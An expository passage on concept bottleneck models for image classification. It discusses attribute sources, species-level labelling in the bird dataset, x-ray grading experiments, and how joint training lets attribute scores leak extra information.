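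Many newer bottleneck models get their attributes from a language model, which can describe any list of classes, however specialised, and can be told to mention only what is visible. An image-and-text model such as CLIP can then score each picture against each description, so nobody has to label the attributes by hand. Unlike this approach, human norms provide evidence that ordinary people know an attribute and associate it with the thing. That evidence matters if ordinary people will read and correct the model's output, but it matters less for x-rays, which specialists read.

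Automatic scoring can also go wrong, because CLIP may detect the category instead of the attribute, as a probe can. Its score for "has hooves" might be high for a zebra whose hooves are hidden, because the rest of the picture looks like a hoofed animal. This problem is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the attribute. A direct comparison of human-written and machine-written attributes would use the same classes and labelling method for both. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for the McRae or CSLB features.

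### One row for every picture

Norms describe kinds of things, but a bottleneck model classifies individual pictures. The easiest way to label the pictures from norms is to give every picture of a class the same attributes, as Silberer and colleagues did to train their classifiers. However, members of a class differ. For one photograph of a motorcycle, the predicted attributes included black, blue, red and white, as well as "different colours". This did no harm in their study, because they averaged the predictions over many pictures to describe motorcycles in general. The predictions are useless as a description of the motorcycle in the photograph, though, and a person asked to correct them would have to start again.

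Koh and colleagues had labels for individual bird pictures but replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures had the label "black wings", every crow picture got it. They did this because a single crowd worker, not a bird expert, had labelled each picture, and some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. The vote removes careless errors, but it also gives males and females of a species the same plumage labels, and young birds the labels of adults. An attribute visible in 40% of a species' pictures is dropped from all of them.

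The vote also makes it hard to tell what the model has learned. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains, every training picture of a bird species has the same attribute labels, while two x-rays with the same arthritis grade can have different ones. A network can therefore reproduce all the bird labels by recognising the species and outputting the attributes assigned to it. Its attribute scores would be excellent, but it would be inferring the attributes from the species rather than the species from the attributes.

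Using species-level values also affects corrections. When Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting the bird model, they took the "true" values from the species' row, so each correction revealed more of the correct species' description, including details that might not hold for the bird in the picture. Accuracy improved substantially after several groups of attributes had been corrected, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the results are optimistic because the simulation left out human error and variation within a species.

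They limited the corrections to parts of the bird that were visible in the picture, but according to the paper's appendix, they set hidden attributes to 0, the same value as "absent". A model that had learned that all crows have black wings would get the value for "no black wings" whenever a crow's wings were out of view. This is the same problem as the zebra's missing hooves, except that the blank is in the correction instead of the table.

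The x-rays provide better evidence because radiologists had graded each one separately on ten attributes, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, so no gains could come from a shared row of attributes. The bottleneck models predicted arthritis severity about as well as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two attributes reduced the error to about 0.3. One of the bottleneck models also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

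Labelling each picture is therefore the best remedy, but it takes a lot of work. Giving each of the bird dataset's 11,788 pictures 112 labels requires about 1.3 million judgements, roughly the number of cells in the McRae matrix. A compromise that needs fewer judgements would keep the norm's row as a list of likely attributes and ask people only whether each one is visible in the picture. That would correct the labels for the plum's pit and the hidden hooves, but it would not add attributes missing from the row.

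### Scores that carry more than the attribute

The attribute scores can also contain information beyond the attributes they are named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives stripes a score of 0.90 for zebras and 0.98 for tigers. Both scores count as "yes", so the network's accuracy on stripes is perfect. But if the second step learns to use the difference, it can distinguish the two animals from the stripes score alone. If a person then sets a zebra's stripes score to 1 to confirm that it has stripes, the model classifies it as a tiger.

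The training method affects how easily this happens. Koh and colleagues compared three methods. In an independent model, the two steps learn separately, and the second learns from the true attribute labels, so it can't learn to use small differences between scores. In a sequential model, the second step learns from the first step's finished predictions. In a joint model, both steps learn together, and training can adjust the first step's attribute scores to make the second step's classifications more accurate. The table shows the results for birds.

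| Model | Species wrong | Attribute labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (read with probes) |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |

Probes recovered the bird attributes from the ordinary network with an average F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck models. If researchers know in advance which attributes they care about, training a network on them works better than probing for them afterwards.

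The joint model's error rate on species is about four percentage points lower than that of the other two bottleneck models, but its attribute error is only slightly lower, at 3.1% instead of 3.4%. With 112 attributes, that is a difference of about a third of an attribute per picture. The sequential model's second step could also adapt to imperfect attribute predictions, but this didn't improve its results. Joint training most likely put extra information about the species into the attribute scores, although Koh and colleagues describe it more neutrally, as refining the attributes to improve the prediction.

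One joint model in their x-ray experiments is a more direct warning. They trained it with very little weight on the attributes compared with the final grade. Replacing its attribute scores with the true values slightly increased its error, whereas the same corrections substantially reduced the error of the other bottleneck models. The model's second step therefore relied on something other than the radiologists' attributes.

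Independent training is the simplest remedy. On both tasks, corrections helped the independent model most, and on the x-rays it had the lowest error of the three models once all ten attributes were set to their true values. Without corrections, it is less accurate than the jointly trained model, by about four percentage points on the birds.

Koh and colleagues also tried a version of their joint bird model that passes on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of raw scores. A raw score can be any number, so correcting one meant choosing an arbitrary high or low value, whereas a person can simply set a probability to 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in this version, but the error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that probabilities make training harder. Probabilities may also leave less room for extra information, in which case some of the lost accuracy had come from leakage.
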